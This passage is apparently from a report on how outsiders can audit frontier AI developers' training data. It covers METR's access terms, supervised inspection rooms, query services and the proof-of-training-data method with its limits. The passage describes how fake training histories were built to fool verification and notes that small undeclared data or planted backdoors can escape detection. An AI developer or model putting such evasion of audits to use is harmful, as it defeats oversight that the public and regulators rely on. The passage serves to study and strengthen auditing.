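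Three other METR projects in 2026 had different terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined internal models at four companies. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic also began hosting a team of METR staff in October, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

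| Project | What METR could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning | METR noted any redactions that mattered to its conclusions |
| October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
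| November assessment of Anthropic's research | Internal evidence, with what METR calls high access | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| Team of six at Anthropic | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | No veto over the team's risk analysis |

Giving auditors more access doesn't always mean the public learns more. METR saw far more for the November assessment than it had for the October review, but it could publish less of the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is the trade-secret argument again. METR could share its main conclusions, state that redactions had occurred and list the kinds of evidence affected, but readers had to take the redacted evidence on trust.

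None of these projects was meant to check where training data came from. No outside auditor appears to have published an audit of a frontier developer's pre-training data, though one could have been done in private. Brundage and colleagues describe access to training data as "highly limited".

### Supervised inspection and set questions

Lawsuits have already produced a workable procedure for inspecting training data. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California agreed with the company that their side could examine training data at its San Francisco office. The data was on a secured computer without an internet connection. Visitors signed confidentiality agreements and could not bring recording devices. They could take notes but not copy the data into them.

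An auditor could work under the same conditions, without the developer sending its corpus anywhere. The weakness is that the developer controls the inspection room. In a separate case, lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the lawyers' work from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but not the original folder structure or file names, and blamed a change the publishers had requested. An auditor would want to control the search tools and keep a separate copy of the results.

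Most people with a question about the data don't need to browse it. A trusted third party could hold a searchable index of a developer's corpus and answer a fixed set of questions, such as whether and how often a passage appears, whether any pages came from a particular domain, and whether users' conversations make up more than 1% of the tokens. The nurse who posted on WardTalk could submit a paragraph and get an answer without seeing anyone else's posts.

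A service like this would need to limit who can ask about what. A competitor that could submit a million domains would soon have Larkfield's list of sources, so the service might accept questions about a website only from its owner. An exact search would also miss passages that the developer had shortened or rewritten. Building the index would cost money, but the larger obstacle is that a novelist who got a "yes" could sue. That is probably why no frontier developer appears to offer such a service.

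Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over different kinds of access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of the target model's internals each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, but access to the internals was decisive for spotting answers that a developer had secretly swapped. Their experiments did not vary access to training data, and there may be no useful trade to make for questions of provenance, because an auditor could make many more queries without learning whether Larkfield had a licence.

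### How a proof of training data works

In an inspection, the auditor has to trust that the corpus on the computer is the one the developer used to train the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this. The developer gives the auditor a training transcript, which consists of the data in order, the training code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training). The auditor then tests whether training on that data could have produced those weights.

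1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It combines the hashes with a number of its choosing to make a seed, and the seed sets both the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. A different corpus would give a different seed and a different order. The developer therefore can't train on one corpus and later find another that fits the same run.
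2. The auditor samples documents and measures how well each checkpoint remembers them. Memorisation here means the average loss on text held out of training minus the loss on the sampled document. A model usually remembers a document best just after training on it, so the biggest jump should come at the right checkpoint.
3. The auditor looks at how far the weights moved between checkpoints. An unusually large move suggests that something is missing from the transcript.
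4. The auditor repeats the training for any suspicious stretch and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones. They won't match exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences, but they should be close.

Suppose Larkfield claims that it trained on a batch of WardTalk posts between its fourth and fifth checkpoints. At the fourth, the average loss is 3.20 on held-out text and 3.19 on the posts, so memorisation is 0.01. At the fifth, the losses are 3.18 and 3.10, so memorisation has risen to 0.08, which supports the claim. If memorisation had stayed near 0.01, the auditor would suspect that Larkfield had skipped the posts or invented the checkpoint.

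Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They then tried to fool it with fake training histories. When they joined checkpoints from two separate runs, the weights jumped at the join and the model seemed to forget everything before it. When they made fake checkpoints by averaging real ones, the memorisation pattern disappeared. They could also detect when a developer had left out as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used in a stretch of training.

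Undeclared data is harder to catch, and it is what most outside auditors would care about. The memorisation test can't find it, because the auditor doesn't have the hidden documents to test. Choi and colleagues caught additions by checking the weights and retraining, including computer code added to a single stretch and equal to 5% of that stretch's data. But they acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would go undetected, and that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. WardTalk's posts make up 0.05% of Larkfield's tokens, a hundredth of the smallest share Choi and colleagues tested, so Larkfield could probably leave the forum out of its transcript without getting caught.

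The method does not cover reinforcement learning either, because the developer would have to hash data that doesn't exist until the model produces it. That excludes much of post-training. The first step also has to happen before training, so the full protection isn't available for models already trained without it. The transcript also can't show where a document came from. It might prove that Larkfield trained on a nurse's post, but the auditor would still need the contract to know whether Larkfield had bought the post.

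The memorisation and ordering checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the original run if the auditor samples 1% of the documents. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches between checkpoints, so retraining one would add about another 5.6%. That share would be a lot of computation for a frontier model, though it would be smaller if the developer saved checkpoints more often. The auditor would also need hardware that can reproduce the training.

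The auditor also has to see the data, weights and code, which developers want to protect. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Later researchers have tried to remove the need for that trust with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a calculation without seeing its inputs. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented one such system, Kaizen, which took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for a network of 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take about six months, even for a model one-twelfth the size of that GPT-2. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger, so for now an auditor who wants proof will have to see the data.

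### Who picks the auditor, and who hears the answer

Developers decide who gets confidential access, unless a court or regulator steps in. A developer can stop inviting a tough evaluator, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Readers sometimes can't tell whom the developer chose. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors.

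METR's record is a partial answer, because it suggests that an invited auditor can criticise its host. Besides its critical review in October, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards.

In both cases, though, METR was criticising an argument about risk, and the company lost little by hearing it. A data auditor might find pirated novels, which could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the novelists, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't normally protect a document from a subpoena. The developers with most to hide would therefore be the least likely to invite an auditor. Only an auditor with legal powers, or one appointed by a regulator, could work without an invitation, and the AI Office has the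 powers but few staff.

Confidential audits also leave out the people whose work and conversations are in the data. The Knight Institute complains in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), its page on a brief supporting public disclosure, that large technology companies control what everyone else can know about their systems. It wants users to be able to make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". Hattingh adds that people recognise some risks only after the information is public, as when an ingredient in a product later turns out to be toxic. David Thiel could investigate LAION-5B without anyone having foreseen his question, because the dataset was public.

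Supporters of confidential access can reply that an auditor may see everything and still publish only short answers. An auditor who inspected Larkfield's records could confirm, without revealing the mix or the price, that the company trained on users' conversations, that every user had agreed, and that it held a licence for each archive it bought. This would work well for questions the auditor thinks to ask, or that someone outside knows enough to suggest. A nurse is unlikely to ask about WardTalk unless Larkfield has said publicly that it buys data from other organisations.
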